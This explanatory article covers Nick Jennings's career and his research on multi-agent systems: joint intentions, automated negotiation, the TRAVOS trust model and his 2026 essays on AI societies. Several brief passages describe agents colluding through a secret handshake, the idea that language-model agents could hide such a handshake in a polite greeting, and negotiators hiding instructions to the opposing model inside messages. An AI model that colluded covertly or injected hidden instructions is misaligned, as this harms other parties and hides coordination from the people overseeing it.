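# Nick Jennings on AI safety, interacting AI agents and national security

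## Who is Nick Jennings, and what is a multi-agent system?

Nicholas Robert Jennings (born 1966) is a British computer scientist who works on software agents, which are programs that perceive their surroundings, decide what to do and act towards a goal without step-by-step instruction. Most of his research is on multi-agent systems, in which several such programs interact. He was the UK government's first Chief Scientific Adviser for National Security, and since 2021 he has been Vice-Chancellor, or head, of Loughborough University. Agents were a specialist subject for most of his career, but in the mid-2020s the large AI companies began to sell their own. Jennings now writes for general readers about what large numbers of agents might do together, and about the benefits and risks.

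### Career and honours

Jennings was born in London but spent his childhood in Dorset, on the Isle of Portland. Both his parents worked for the prison service, his father as an officer and his mother as an administrator, he said in Archives of IT's *Prof Nick Jennings full interview transcript* (2020). He took a degree in computer science at Exeter and in 1988 went to Queen Mary, part of the University of London, where he finished his doctorate in 1992. His thesis was about joint intentions, which are shared commitments to a goal, with agreed conditions for dropping it and a duty to tell the others when doing so. He stayed on as lecturer, reader and then professor.

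In 1999 he moved to the University of Southampton, where he became Regius Professor of Computer Science in 2014. The Crown awards the chair, which was the first in that subject in the UK, according to the Royal Society's profile *Professor Nicholas Jennings CB FREng FRS*. He held the government post while at Southampton, from 2010 to 2015 according to Archives of IT. He moved to Imperial College London in 2016 as Vice-Provost for Research and Enterprise, and to Loughborough in October 2021. He has also been involved in several start-ups, including the cyber-security company Darktrace.

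Jennings has published over 700 articles, worked with some 500 co-authors and supervised 55 doctoral students, according to *Professor Nick Jennings*, his official Loughborough University profile. The profile groups his main contributions into three areas: automated negotiation; cooperation and coordination between agents, including trust; and methods for building complex software from agents. He was the lead architect of one of the first industrial multi-agent systems, which was used for electricity transportation. Later projects scheduled aircraft engine repairs with Rolls-Royce and dispatched teams of field engineers for BT.

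Several institutions credit this work with saving lives and helping to win Olympic medals, but they use nearly the same words as his university biography, so they are probably not independent confirmation. The details, as Loughborough University describes them, are more modest. After the 2015 earthquake in Nepal, Jennings and the charity Rescue Global used a multi-agent system to identify villages that the charity's standard approach had missed, and those villages received water filters. His software also assessed and predicted race conditions for the 2012 British sailing team, which won one gold medal and four silvers, though forecasts are only one factor in winning a race.

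Jennings received two major honours in 2026. One was the Award for Research Excellence from the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), which rewards a career of consistently good research that has produced several substantial results. IJCAI cited his algorithms for coordination, principles for teamwork between people and agents, and applications. Earlier winners include John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and Geoffrey Hinton, according to Loughborough University's *Vice-Chancellor receives one of artificial intelligence's highest international honours*. In 1999, Jennings became the first recipient based in Europe of the Computers and Thought Award, IJCAI's prize for younger researchers.

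The other honour is the Faraday Medal of the Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a professional body for engineers. The IET gives it at most once a year, to people of any nationality, for notable scientific or industrial achievement in engineering or for conspicuous service to science, engineering and technology. The IET said Jennings received it for helping to found "agentic AI and multiagent systems", defining the field's basic concepts and developing its first real-world applications. Headlines in the trade press, such as Laboratory News' *Agentic AI pioneer wins IET Faraday Medal* (2026), led with "agentic AI", a name nobody used for the field when Jennings entered it.

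### What makes a program an agent

The word "agentic" comes from psychology, where Albert Bandura used it in 1986 to describe the human capacity to act intentionally and take charge of one's circumstances. People began applying it to AI only in the 2020s, long after computer scientists had a working definition of an agent. The usual reference for that definition is *Intelligent agents: theory and practice*, which Jennings wrote with Michael Wooldridge and published in the *Knowledge Engineering Review* in 1995. The paper has more than 12,000 citations.

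*Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (Botti, 2025), a critical survey of the new vocabulary, restates the definition of an agent as a computing system that sits in some environment and can act flexibly and autonomously to meet its design objectives. Four properties add detail to this definition, and a travel-booking agent can illustrate all of them. Suppose its user has to be in Edinburgh by ten on Thursday morning and will pay up to £150.

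- **Autonomy** means working without direct human supervision. The agent compares trains, picks one and pays for it, and does not come back for approval at each step.
- **Reactivity** means noticing changes in the environment and responding in time. The rail company cancels the train at six in the morning, and the agent has found another seat before the traveller leaves home.
- **Pro-activeness** means taking the initiative towards a goal. Nothing has gone wrong, but the last train home leaves before the meeting ends, so the agent starts looking for a room.
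- **Social ability** means dealing with other agents or with people, whether to cooperate or to compete. The agent contacts the hotel's own booking agent, asks for a late check-in and bargains over the price.

A system can have these properties to different degrees, and can have some without the others. Botti's example of a very simple agent is a thermostat, which reads the temperature, compares it with the set point and switches the heating on or off. It has limited autonomy and reactivity, but it takes no initiative and does not interact with other agents. The properties can also conflict. A booking agent that changed its plan at every two-minute delay would never settle on a journey, but one that never changed its plan would leave its user stranded when the plan failed. Much of the difficulty in building an agent lies in finding the right balance, which the definition does not specify.

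### Several agents, or one program in parts?

Dividing a large program into parts does not make it a multi-agent system. A travel website may have separate modules for searching, payment and tickets. The search module runs whenever the main program calls it and returns a result. It cannot refuse a call, and it has no goals of its own. One company owns all the modules and can rewrite any of them.

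The hotel's agent in the example, by contrast, works for the hotel. It has information that the hotel would rather keep private, such as the number of empty rooms and the lowest acceptable price, and it can turn down an offer. The travel agent therefore cannot call it as a program calls a module, and has to propose something it will accept. In *The Age of AI Societies*, an essay on his university blog, Jennings (2026) describes the general case as interaction between agents for different participants, who have different information and objectives and keep control of their own decisions. He contrasts this with a "centralised oracle", a single system that gathers everything in one place and works out the answer.

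The agents in a multi-agent system often have different owners, but they do not need to. Jennings and colleagues built a network of sensors to monitor the Briksdalsbreen glacier in Norway. The sensors all serve the same research project, and they coordinate their readings to make the best use of limited power and radio channels. The network differs from an ordinary program split into parts because the sensors make decisions locally, with no central program directing each one.

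In *The next frontier is not artificial intelligence, it's artificial societies*, an article for the website The Conversation, Jennings recalls that early systems had tens of agents working on a common objective, while later ones brought together agents with different owners and sometimes competing aims. Botti similarly distinguishes benevolent agents, which collaborate, from self-interested ones, which compete. If every agent serves the same owner, the main problem is to coordinate them. When owners differ, the problem is harder, because an agent may get a better result for its owner by bluffing, holding back information or breaking a promise, and no single designer can prevent this by rewriting the code on both sides. This is why negotiation and trust take up so much of Jennings's research.

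### From written rules to language models

In the 1990s, designers explicitly programmed how an agent made decisions. One well-known design, the belief-desire-intention model, kept separate records of the agent's beliefs, its goals and the plans it had committed to. Anyone with access to the program could inspect those records.

Communication between agents was just as formal. Researchers borrowed from the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle the idea that saying something is also doing something, such as asking or promising, and built languages in which every message carried a label for the act it performed. According to Botti, two agents had to share a formal notation for the content, a vocabulary that fixed what the terms meant, and a language for the acts. In 1996 the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents began to issue standards so that agents from different developers could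 communicate. Designers had to agree on all of this before the travel agent and the hotel's agent could do business.

Most AI agents of 2025 and 2026 use a large language model instead of written rules. The model learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The software around it supplies a goal and a record of recent events, and the model produces text that specifies the next action. The software then carries out that action, perhaps by searching the web, running code or sending a message, and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats. Such an agent can attempt tasks for which nobody wrote a rule, and it can negotiate with any hotel that answers email. But its designers can't look up a list of its intentions, as they could with a rule-based agent, and the same request can lead to different actions on different occasions.

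A language model on its own does badly on the four properties, because it produces text in response to a prompt and then stops. Most of the newer agents' agency comes from the software around the model and the permissions people grant. One example is the AI Village, a project of the research initiative AI Digest. Kozobarich (2026), in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, reports that it began with four agents running for two hours a day and grew to 27 running for eight. Each agent has its own virtual computer and memory files, and they share a group chat, email and documents.

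Social ability is the clearest of the four properties in these agents, since they converse in ordinary language with one another and with people. They also have some autonomy, and the organisers set how much by deciding how long the agents run and what they can access. Reactivity depends on whether the software runs the model again when something changes; an agent will miss a cancelled train if nobody has set it to watch for cancellations. Pro-activeness is harder to judge. People usually set the goals in the Village, each of which lasts one to three weeks, and the agents work out how to pursue them. Every few weeks the models may choose their own goals, which have ranged from philosophical conversations with humans to a bot that fetches NASA's picture of the day. It is debatable whether these choices show initiative or are just further responses to a prompt. Kozobarich, who followed the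 project as an outside observer, calls it closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment, so it illustrates the properties but doesn't measure how reliably agents have them.

Botti concludes that "agentic AI" is mostly a new label for agents, and "multiagentic" for multi-agent systems, and that developers who ignore the earlier work risk reinventing it. Jennings is less bothered by the label, which he used in the title of his award lecture, but he agrees about the substance, writing in his August essay that the technology is new while "the underpinning science is not". Both men have spent their careers in the older field and have some interest in its being relevant. They are right about definitions, since the 1995 properties apply unchanged to the new agents. Showing that the old methods for cooperation and bargaining also carry over requires further argument, because many of them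 relied on explicit rules and fixed message formats that language-model agents do not need to have.

### His public statements in order of date

Jennings has given his views on AI and society mainly in interviews, short articles and talks. Their dates matter, because remarks made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 concern an earlier generation of systems.

- **12 March 2020:** an interview with Elisabetta Mori for the Archives of IT, covering his life and career.
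- **17 August 2026:** *The Age of AI Societies*, the blog essay, which argues that the next breakthrough will come from understanding how agents interact and not from cleverer individual agents.
- **18 August 2026:** the date IJCAI set for his award lecture, "The Past, Present and Future of Agentic AI". The abstract, in IJCAI's *Invited Talks*, promises much the same argument, with a history of the field in front of it.
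- **September 2026:** the Conversation article, which takes the argument to general readers and adds a warning that groups of AI systems can be harder to predict than single ones.

Two further interviews, with the Royal Academy of Engineering and the website Big Think, have no established date, so they are not safe evidence that his views have changed or stayed the same. He has also written opinion pieces for Times Higher Education, a publication about universities. One, on what AI can do for teaching and research, mentions ChatGPT, so it cannot be earlier than 2023. In another, he and Andrew Chadwick urge universities to help combat AI disinformation. In a third, he and Bashir Al-Hashimi argue that people must remain accountable for research in which AI has helped. In a short statement under his name on an undated Loughborough University web page, he says people will find ever more creative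 uses for AI but need to progress responsibly and keep asking about its risks, benefits and long-term impact.

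## How do software agents cooperate, bargain and decide whom to trust?

Jennings's claim that old science underlies the new agents depends mostly on three lines of research. Joint intentions, the subject of his thesis, keep a team coordinated when its work goes wrong. Automated negotiation lets agents with different owners settle a price. Trust models help an agent judge whether another will do what it agreed to do. He and his colleagues developed all three in enough detail to program between 1992 and 2006. In 2004 his team also won a contest by using programs that cooperated with each other to the disadvantage of everyone else.

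### When a team member may stop

Jennings began working on joint intentions to solve a practical problem. He had built GRATE, a software framework that let separate expert programs work together, and had used it to find faults in an electricity network and in the controller of a particle accelerator. The agents cooperated well until something unexpected happened. *Coordination Through Joint Intentions in Industrial Multi-Agent Systems* reports that some agents then carried on with a task that another agent already knew to be pointless. Some dropped a request in favour of a more urgent job without telling the agent that had made it. Others waited for results from work that another agent had abandoned.

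The AI researchers Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque had already proposed part of a remedy. In their theory, members of a team with a joint goal start with a shared belief that the goal has not yet been reached and that they all want to reach it. Each member then stays committed until the whole team believes that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer needed. Suppose several people are trying to lift a table, and one of them discovers that it is nailed to the floor. She has no reason to go on lifting, but she is now committed to telling the others, because they don't know about the nails.

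Jennings (1992), in *Joint Intentions as a Model of Multi-Agent Cooperation in Complex Dynamic Environments*, his doctoral thesis, argued that a shared goal is not enough. A government and its central bank may both want lower inflation, and may both want to coordinate, but they are not acting jointly unless they can agree on a plan. His own model, joint responsibility, therefore adds a commitment to the plan. An agent may drop that commitment in four cases:

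- The result that a step should produce is already available.
- The team has followed the plan and it has not produced the result.
- Some step cannot be carried out.
- Some agreed step has not been carried out.

A team's joint work ends when its goal is achieved, impossible or pointless. If only the plan has failed, the team can try again, reschedule or look for another route. In both cases, the agent that discovers this must try to tell every other member and give the reason, so that they can stop any work that has become useless.

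In the electricity application, which Jennings modelled on a real network in northern Spain, three agents diagnosed faults together. One worked out which area had lost power, another monitored the disturbance, and a third proposed and checked explanations. The third also organised the team by asking the other two whether they would take part, then agreeing a starting time for each step. An agent whose tasks clashed compared their priorities. In one of the thesis's examples, the first agent has to identify the affected area between times 20 and 35, but has already planned another check for times 19 to 29. The new task has priority 7 and the old one 6, so the agent moves the old one to start at 36. This pushes a third task, with priority 3, back to 47.

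Jennings compared three kinds of team on this problem. In the first, agents followed joint responsibility. In the second, agents had individual intentions but formed no explicit groups. In the third, agents set up joint intentions as in the first, but abandoned the joint work without telling anyone when it became unsustainable. The comparison between the first and third kinds is the most informative, because it comes close to isolating the effect of the duty to tell others. The thesis tested separate cases for an unattainable goal, a goal that had lost its purpose and several kinds of plan failure. It also varied the communication delay and the processing power available for coordination.

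Jennings reports in his summary that the responsible teams behaved "significantly more coherently" than the other two, and that their advantage grew as the environment became less predictable. The extra processing was negligible. The summary has no figures to show how large the advantage was, and Jennings was testing his own model in an application he knew well. He developed the work further in a 1995 article on industrial systems in *Artificial Intelligence*.

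### How a program haggles

Joint responsibility applies to agents that share a goal, but agents for a buyer and a seller usually have different goals, and neither side has any reason to reveal the worst terms it would accept. *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents* (Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, 1998) sets out a method for this situation. The method came out of a system for the telecoms company BT, in which agents representing different departments negotiated over the work of preparing a customer's quotation. Several outside agents could check the customer's credit, and the customer service agent bargained with them over price, quality, completion time and the penalty for breaking the contract. The departments' agents mostly cooperated with each other, but negotiations with the outside agents were purely competitive.

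Each agent scores every issue from 0 to 1 and gives it a weight, and the weighted total is the value of an offer. The two sides take turns making offers. An agent accepts an offer if it scores better than the counter-offer the agent is about to make. Otherwise, the agent sends the counter-offer, or withdraws if its deadline has passed.

The remaining problem is how to choose the counter-offer. One family of rules depends only on the time left. For a buyer bargaining over price, the rule is:

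offer at time t = min + a(t) × (max − min)

a(t) = k + (1 − k) × (t/T)^(1/b)

Here min is the lowest price in the buyer's range, max is the most it will pay, and T is its deadline. The fraction a(t) is how far the buyer has moved from min towards max, and it reaches 1 at the deadline. The constant k sets the opening offer, so with k = 0 the buyer starts at min. A seller starts high and comes down, so its rule uses 1 − a(t) in place of a(t).

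The number b controls when the agent concedes. With b = 1, it concedes at a steady rate. With b below 1, it concedes little until the deadline is close. Negotiation researchers call this a Boulware tactic, after a General Electric executive famous for take-it-or-leave-it wage offers. With b above 1, the agent makes most of its concessions early, which the paper calls a Conceder tactic.

Suppose a buyer will raise its offer from £100 to as much as £200, and a seller will lower its price from £240 to as little as £140. They have ten minutes to agree, and k = 0 for both. The seller uses b = 0.5, so the exponent 1/b is 2. The table gives the seller's asking price and the offers of two possible buyers.

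| Minute | Seller (b = 0.5) | Patient buyer (b = 0.5) | Hasty buyer (b = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £240 | £100 | £100 |
| 2 | £236 | £104 | £145 |
| 4 | £224 | £116 | £163 |
| 6 | £204 | £136 | £177 |
| 8 | £176 | £164 | £189 |
| 10 | £140 | £200 | £200 |

The patient buyer's offer meets the seller's price when 100 + 100a = 240 − 100a, which gives a = 0.7 and a price of £170 after about 8.4 minutes. The hasty buyer meets the seller about a minute sooner, after about 7.4 minutes, but pays about £16 more, roughly £186. Because the sides take turns, the deal would fall near the crossing point but not exactly on it. If the buyer makes offers on even minutes and the seller on odd ones, the seller accepts £164 from the patient buyer and £189 from the hasty one.

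An agent may also concede faster as some resource runs out, or imitate its opponent by matching each concession with one of similar size. It can combine these rules with one based on time. If the time rule gives £150, the imitation rule gives £130 and the agent gives the time rule three times the weight, it offers £145. The weights can change during the negotiation, so that an agent with plenty of time imitates its opponent at first and gives the time rule more weight later.

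Faratin and colleagues tested the tactics in 200 simulated settings, in which one buyer and one seller bargained over price alone and some deal was always possible. On average, agents that conceded at a roughly steady rate did best, with imitators close behind. The researchers had expected the patient Boulware agents to do best when deadlines were long, as the example suggests. Those agents did very well when they reached a deal, but they reached significantly fewer deals than the rest. Agents that conceded quickly usually got a deal, but a poor one.

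Some early results came from the experiment's set-up rather than the tactics. Buyers at first did better than sellers, partly because some imitators copied concessions in percentage terms, and 10 per cent of a seller's £240 is more than 10 per cent of a buyer's £100. Buyers also had an advantage because they always made the first offer, so the experimenters began to choose the first bidder at random. The best value of b therefore depends on the opponents and the procedure, and cannot be calculated from the formula alone.

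### Putting a number on trust

Trust models deal with the risk that a seller agrees to a good price but doesn't deliver. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006), which Jennings co-wrote, defined trust as one agent's estimate of the probability that another will do what it agreed to do. In this model, an agent starts with its own experience and uses other agents' reports when it has too little of its own.

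Suppose a supplier has kept eight promises and broken two. The simple success rate is 8 out of 10, or 0.8. TRAVOS adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

trust = (8 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.75

The additions represent the assumption, before any dealings, that every level of reliability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. A stranger therefore gets a trust figure of 1/2, and one kept promise raises it only to 2/3. The trust figure is the average of a beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each level of reliability is given the evidence.

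The same curve gives the agent's confidence in its estimate, which is the probability that the true reliability lies within a chosen margin of it. With a margin of 0.1 on either side, confidence is about 58 per cent after eight promises kept and two broken, and about 99 per cent after 80 kept and 20 broken, although the trust figure rises only to 0.79. If confidence is below a set minimum, the agent asks others about their dealings with the supplier.

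If these witnesses are honest, and the supplier treats everyone alike, the agent can add their successes and failures to its own. But a witness may praise a partner, disparage a competitor or exaggerate its experience. In an example from the paper, an agent has a trust estimate of about 0.66, which corresponds to about 800 dealings. A witness who claims about 10,000 dealings, half of them bad, would lower that estimate to 0.51.

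TRAVOS therefore checks each witness's record before using its report:

1. It divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bands and finds the band that contains the witness's present opinion.
2. It looks up earlier occasions when this witness gave an opinion in the same band, and counts how often the agent's own dealings then went well.
3. From those counts it calculates the probability that an opinion of this kind from this witness is accurate.
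4. It moves the opinion towards 0.5 according to that probability, and also reduces the amount of experience the opinion stands for.

If a witness rates a supplier at 0.9 and the witness's calculated accuracy is 0.25, the adjusted rating is 0.5 + 0.25 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.6. A witness with an accuracy of zero has no influence, however many dealings it claims. The method discounts inaccurate witnesses whatever the reason for their errors, including honest ones whom suppliers happen to treat differently as well as liars.

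The tests used a simulated market with 101 suppliers, whose reliability ran from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and 20 witnesses. Some witnesses were accurate, some added random error and some gave the most misleading reports they could, such as 0.1 instead of 0.9. Teacy and colleagues compared TRAVOS with the Beta Reputation System, an earlier model that ignores opinions far from the average. This works when most witnesses are honest, but the model does not learn from experience.

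Whenever any witnesses lied, TRAVOS did at least as well as the older system, and its errors shrank as it gained experience of each witness. It got useful information from the reports even when half the witnesses lied. When all 20 lied, both models did worse than an agent that rated every supplier 0.5, though TRAVOS's errors were smaller. The older system had a small advantage when every witness was noisy and the agent had fewer than ten past dealings with each. In those cases the witnesses' errors cancelled out on average, so discarding extreme opinions worked well.

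When half the witnesses lied and an agent had only ten past dealings with each, adding their reports sometimes made its estimates worse than those based on direct experience alone. The problem disappeared at 20 dealings. Relying on reputation can therefore do harm in a new market, where an agent also has the least experience of its own.

The TRAVOS paper acknowledges a larger weakness: the model assumes that an agent's behaviour does not change over time. Suppose a supplier honours 100 small orders and then cheats on a large one. Its trust figure falls only from 101/102, or 0.99, to 0.98, because the model counts each order as one outcome, whatever its size, and gives old evidence as much weight as new. The paper recommends assessing different kinds of obligation separately, which would help if the buyer realised that the large order was a different kind.

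### The 2004 prisoner's dilemma contest

TRAVOS protects an agent from individual liars, but dishonest agents can also work together. Jennings's team gave a well-known demonstration of this in a competition based on the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. The usual scores are as follows.

| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
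|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 points each | You get 0, the other gets 5 |
| You defect | You get 5, the other gets 0 | 1 point each |

In a single round, a player scores more by defecting, whatever the other player does. If both defect, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If the game is repeated, though, a player can reward cooperation and punish defection in later rounds. Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran tournaments in which every program played this repeated game against every other. The winner was tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

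The 2004 contest marked the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's book on the subject and attracted 223 entries, 60 of them from the University of Southampton team that Jennings led. The Southampton programs opened each game with a fixed sequence of five to ten moves, which worked as a secret handshake. When two of them recognised each other, the chosen winner defected for the rest of the game and its partner cooperated, so the winner scored 5 points a round and the partner nothing. A program that did not get the handshake back kept defecting, which held down the scores of rival entries.

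Southampton's programs took the first three places. Many of its other entries finished near the bottom because they were designed to lose to the team's favourites. This lowered the team's combined score, since each such pairing earned 5 points a round in total, while two cooperating programs earn 6. The strategy worked because the contest ranked programs individually, so the points that the losing entries gave away didn't count against the winners.

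The team did not cheat in the ordinary sense, because the organisers allowed multiple entries and no rule forbade the tactic. It was still collusion, meaning cooperation between agents that harms others or defeats the purpose of the rules they act under. The contest was meant to test how well a strategy does against independent opponents, but many of the winners' opponents were deliberately giving them points, which pushed other entrants down the rankings.

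The victory can also count as good research on teamwork, which is how the team presented it. Rogers, Dash, Ramchurn and colleagues, including Jennings, studied a version of the game in which moves sometimes go wrong in *Coordinating team players within a noisy Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma tournament* (2007). They showed that recognising a teammate in this version is the same mathematical problem as sending a message over a bad telephone line, and solved it with error-correcting codes. The handshake and the division of roles would be admirable in a rescue team. Whether such coordination is teamwork or collusion depends on whom it harms, and an observer who sees only the agents' messages may not be able to tell.

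### Do the methods suit language-model agents?

These methods rely on conditions that their designers could arrange. Jennings gave every GRATE agent the same understanding of joint action, so an agent that agreed to a proposal also accepted the whole code of conduct, and no agent had to explain what joining a team involved. He could also expect the group of agents to stay much the same, since membership of an industrial control system seldom changes.

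An agent built on a language model can write "I'll do the survey" without creating any record of a commitment. Newer technical standards solve only part of this problem. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, published in 2025, lets agents from different companies advertise their abilities and exchange tasks, but much of the content can be ordinary text, so one agent may treat "I'll look into it" as a promise when the other does not.

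The failures that led Jennings to joint responsibility have reappeared in teams of language-model agents. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2025) examined records of such teams at work and sorted the failures into 14 types. These include withholding information that other agents need, ignoring what other agents have said, and not recognising when a task should end. GRATE's agents had much the same faults in 1992. This is good evidence that Jennings's diagnosis still applies, though it doesn't prove that joint responsibility would fix the new systems.

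Developers could probably restore much of this remedy in the software around the model. The software could keep a list of joint commitments, require a reason before an agent drops one, and automatically send that reason to the whole team. The model would still have to judge whether a goal had become impossible, and it could be wrong. GRATE made that judgement using rules an engineer could read.

Negotiation is difficult for a different reason. The 1998 rule needs a price range, a deadline and a way to score offers, all of which it keeps private, but people rarely give an assistant such exact preferences. A traveller who asks for "somewhere nice, not too expensive" has not specified a maximum price, so the agent has to infer one. A language model that knows the maximum may also reveal it in response to a clever question, a risk the 1998 rule avoids because it accepts only numbers as input.

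Two studies from 2025 suggest how much of the older theory still applies. Vaccaro, Caosun, Ju and colleagues, in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran a competition in which people wrote instructions for language-model negotiators, which then held well over 100,000 negotiations. Principles from research on human bargaining still helped to explain the results, but some entrants used tricks that the older theory does not cover, such as hiding instructions to the opposing model inside a message. Bansal, Hua, Huang and colleagues, in *Magentic Marketplace*, built a simulated market of agents for customers and businesses. The customers' agents strongly favoured the first proposal they received, so replying quickly mattered far more than making a good offer. None of the tactics in the 1998 paper favours early offers in this way, since an agent there accepts an offer only if it beats the one it was about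 to make.

A sensible compromise is to let ordinary code set the price and decide when to accept, while the language model handles the conversation. This would keep the buyer's limit hidden from the model, and the owner could check the concessions afterwards. It works best for goods with a few measurable features. When the parties have to work out what they want as they talk, the language model may be more useful than the code because it can raise issues that nobody listed in advance.

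Trust models cope quite well with inconsistency in language-model agents. TRAVOS, for example, treats reliability as a probability, so it can represent an agent that handles the same request correctly nine times out of ten. Changes to an agent are harder to handle, because a company can replace the underlying model overnight and keep the agent's name. The record of past dealings then describes a system that no longer exists. Giving recent dealings more weight would help, but agents relying on that record would still experience some failures before their estimates caught up.

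TRAVOS also depends on reliable identities. A supplier that has kept two promises and broken eight has a trust figure of 3/12, or 0.25. If it can register under a new name, its figure returns to 0.5, so it loses little by cheating unless new names are expensive or somebody verifies them. A related problem is that TRAVOS treats witnesses' opinions as independent when it combines their reports. Twenty agents built on the same language model may all misjudge a supplier in the same way, and TRAVOS would then treat their shared mistake as strong evidence.

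Verified identities would also make collusion harder. The organisers of the 2004 contest knew which programs came from Southampton, so they could have limited each team to one entry or scored teams by their average. In an open market, one owner could run many agents under unrelated names. Southampton's programs also had to use their opening moves for a handshake, which an alert opponent could in principle have noticed. Agents that converse in ordinary language could hide a handshake far more easily, for example by using an agreed phrase in a polite greeting.

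## What does he mean by AI societies, and is he right about them?

Jennings uses the term "AI society" to mean a large number of AI agents that cooperate, compete and settle conflicts with one another, usually on behalf of different people and organisations. He set out the idea in his two essays of August and September 2026, in which he makes two claims. The first is that a group of agents can be harder to predict than any of its members, and there is good evidence for this. The second is that the next breakthrough in AI will come from organising agents rather than making them cleverer. This claim is less secure, partly because he states it in several versions.

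### The argument of the two essays

In the August essay, Jennings argues that hardly any interesting problem involves one AI agent working alone. He thinks many people overlook this when they assume that once individual systems are capable enough, the rest is mostly engineering. An agent that buys a company's supplies has to negotiate with suppliers and with banks, which will still make their own decisions however clever the agent becomes. One that plans deliveries has to deal with warehouses, customs systems and transport firms.

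He therefore distinguishes cognitive intelligence, the ability to reason, learn and plan, from social intelligence, the ability to deal with others. He thinks the field is preoccupied with cognitive intelligence. He argues that human civilisation arose because large numbers of people learned to cooperate, specialise, build institutions and trust one another, not because one person became exceptionally clever, and he expects AI to go through a similar change. He wants researchers to work out, among other things, how to divide responsibilities within a team and how agents that have never met can come to trust each other.

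In the September article, Jennings applies the idea to everyday life, asking readers to imagine millions of agents at work. A person's own agent might negotiate a mortgage with the bank's agent, schedule surgery with the hospital's, and change travel plans by dealing directly with the agents of airlines, hotels and insurers.

The claim about prediction is nearly the same in both essays, but the claim about progress varies even within the August essay. Jennings first puts it most boldly, writing that "The next breakthrough in AI will not come from smarter agents." Later, he writes that organising collections of models will shape the next phase of AI more than improving individual models will. Later still, he calls organisation "equally important" and accepts that the problem of making individual systems more intelligent is far from solved. Few researchers would dispute this mildest version,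 but the boldest is a forecast that one major advance by a single model would refute.

### A supply chain in which every agent does its job

The September article gives an example of what can go wrong. One agent works for a manufacturer that needs components, and another for a supplier that wants as much revenue as possible. Others manage transport, stock and warehouses. Jennings writes that each agent may do exactly what its designer intended, but the important question is whether the system they create behaves sensibly.

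He doesn't take the example further, but a few invented numbers can show how agents that each act sensibly can produce a bad result together. Suppose a shop, a manufacturer and a component supplier each use an agent to manage stock. At the end of every week, each agent orders enough to bring its firm's stock up to twice that week's sales, and the delivery arrives before the next week starts. For months the shop sells 100 units a week, so every order in the chain is for 100. Then the shop's sales rise to 110 a week and stay there.

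| | Before the rise | First week | Second week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's sales | 100 | 110 | 110 |
| Shop's order to the manufacturer | 100 | 130 | 110 |
| Manufacturer's order to the supplier | 100 | 190 | 70 |
| Supplier's order for raw materials | 100 | 370 | 0 |

The shop starts the first week with 200 units and sells 110, leaving 90. Its agent's stock target is now 220, so it orders 130. The manufacturer's agent treats this as a 30 per cent rise in demand and, following the same rule, orders 190 components. The supplier's agent then orders 370 units of raw material. A week later the supplier has so much stock that its agent orders nothing, although the shop's customers are still buying 110 units.

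Operations researchers call this the bullwhip effect, and they studied it in supply chains run by people long before anyone sold AI agents. No agent in the example is faulty, and a tester who examined only the supplier's agent would see it follow its rule perfectly. The firms could solve the problem by sharing the shop's sales figures with everyone, but the shop may want to keep those secret from other businesses. A cleverer agent at the supplier might also guess that the jump in orders was temporary. So the example supports the claim about prediction better than it supports the claim about progress.

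Even the claim about prediction needs some care, because someone who knew all three ordering rules could have worked out the result by hand. But in a real supply chain, firms keep such rules private, and an agent built on a large language model may not have a fixed rule to disclose.

Groups can also be easier to predict than their members. An insurer can forecast the number of crashes among 100,000 drivers far more accurately than it can tell whether a particular driver will crash, because most accidents are independent and the differences average out. Averaging stops working when a group's members react to one another, as the ordering agents do, or share the same weakness, which is likely if they all use the same language model. Jennings claims only that a group *can* be harder to predict, and he is right about groups of these kinds.

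### The drawbacks he named in 2000

Jennings made much the same point 26 years earlier in *On agent-based software engineering*, an article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. Most of the article argues for agents. Large software systems are hard to build, and he proposed building them from parts that make their own decisions, including how to interact with one another, while the program runs. But he also named two drawbacks. The pattern and outcome of the agents' interactions are inherently unpredictable. Emergent behaviour, which is group behaviour that can't be inferred from how each member behaves alone, also makes it very difficult, and sometimes impossible, to predict the whole system from its parts.

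He listed three ways to reduce the problem:

- Use rules of interaction that engineers can analyse mathematically in advance, such as those of a simple auction.
- Give the agents a rigid organisation, so that it is settled beforehand which agent directs which.
- Limit what the agents may deal with each other about, and how.

The bargaining method that Jennings and his colleagues published in 1998 already followed some of this advice, since its agents could exchange only offers. He recognised that all three remedies take away some of the flexibility that makes agents useful. For the longer term, he wanted a better understanding of how the behaviour of individual agents and that of the whole system affect each other.

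The article shows that Jennings knew about the risk of unpredictable groups before the subject became fashionable. It also complicates his 2026 claim that the science beneath agentic AI is not new, because he also says the next breakthrough will come from understanding societies of agents, which is roughly the understanding he found missing in 2000. Researchers have had many of the right questions for decades, and good answers for small groups with fixed rules. They do not yet have a general method for predicting what a large, open group of agents will do.

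### Three ways for a group to fail

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a technical report by more than 40 researchers for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is the fullest recent survey of the problem. It sorts failures by whether people want the agents to cooperate and whether the agents have the same objective.

**Miscoordination** happens when agents share an objective but choose incompatible actions. Driving on either side of the road is safe, for example, as long as everyone chooses the same side.

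**Conflict** happens when agents have different objectives and end up with a result that could have been better for at least one of them without being worse for any other. The term covers much more than fighting. For example, if every fishing boat takes as much as it can from a lake, the fish run out and all the owners lose. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment in which Piatti and others tested 15 language models on sharing a fishery, a pasture or a limited capacity to absorb pollution. Even with the most advanced models, the shared resource survived in only 54 per cent of cases.

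**Collusion** is cooperation where people want competition, as in the 2004 prisoner's dilemma contest. The survey's historical example involves pricing software in the German petrol market.

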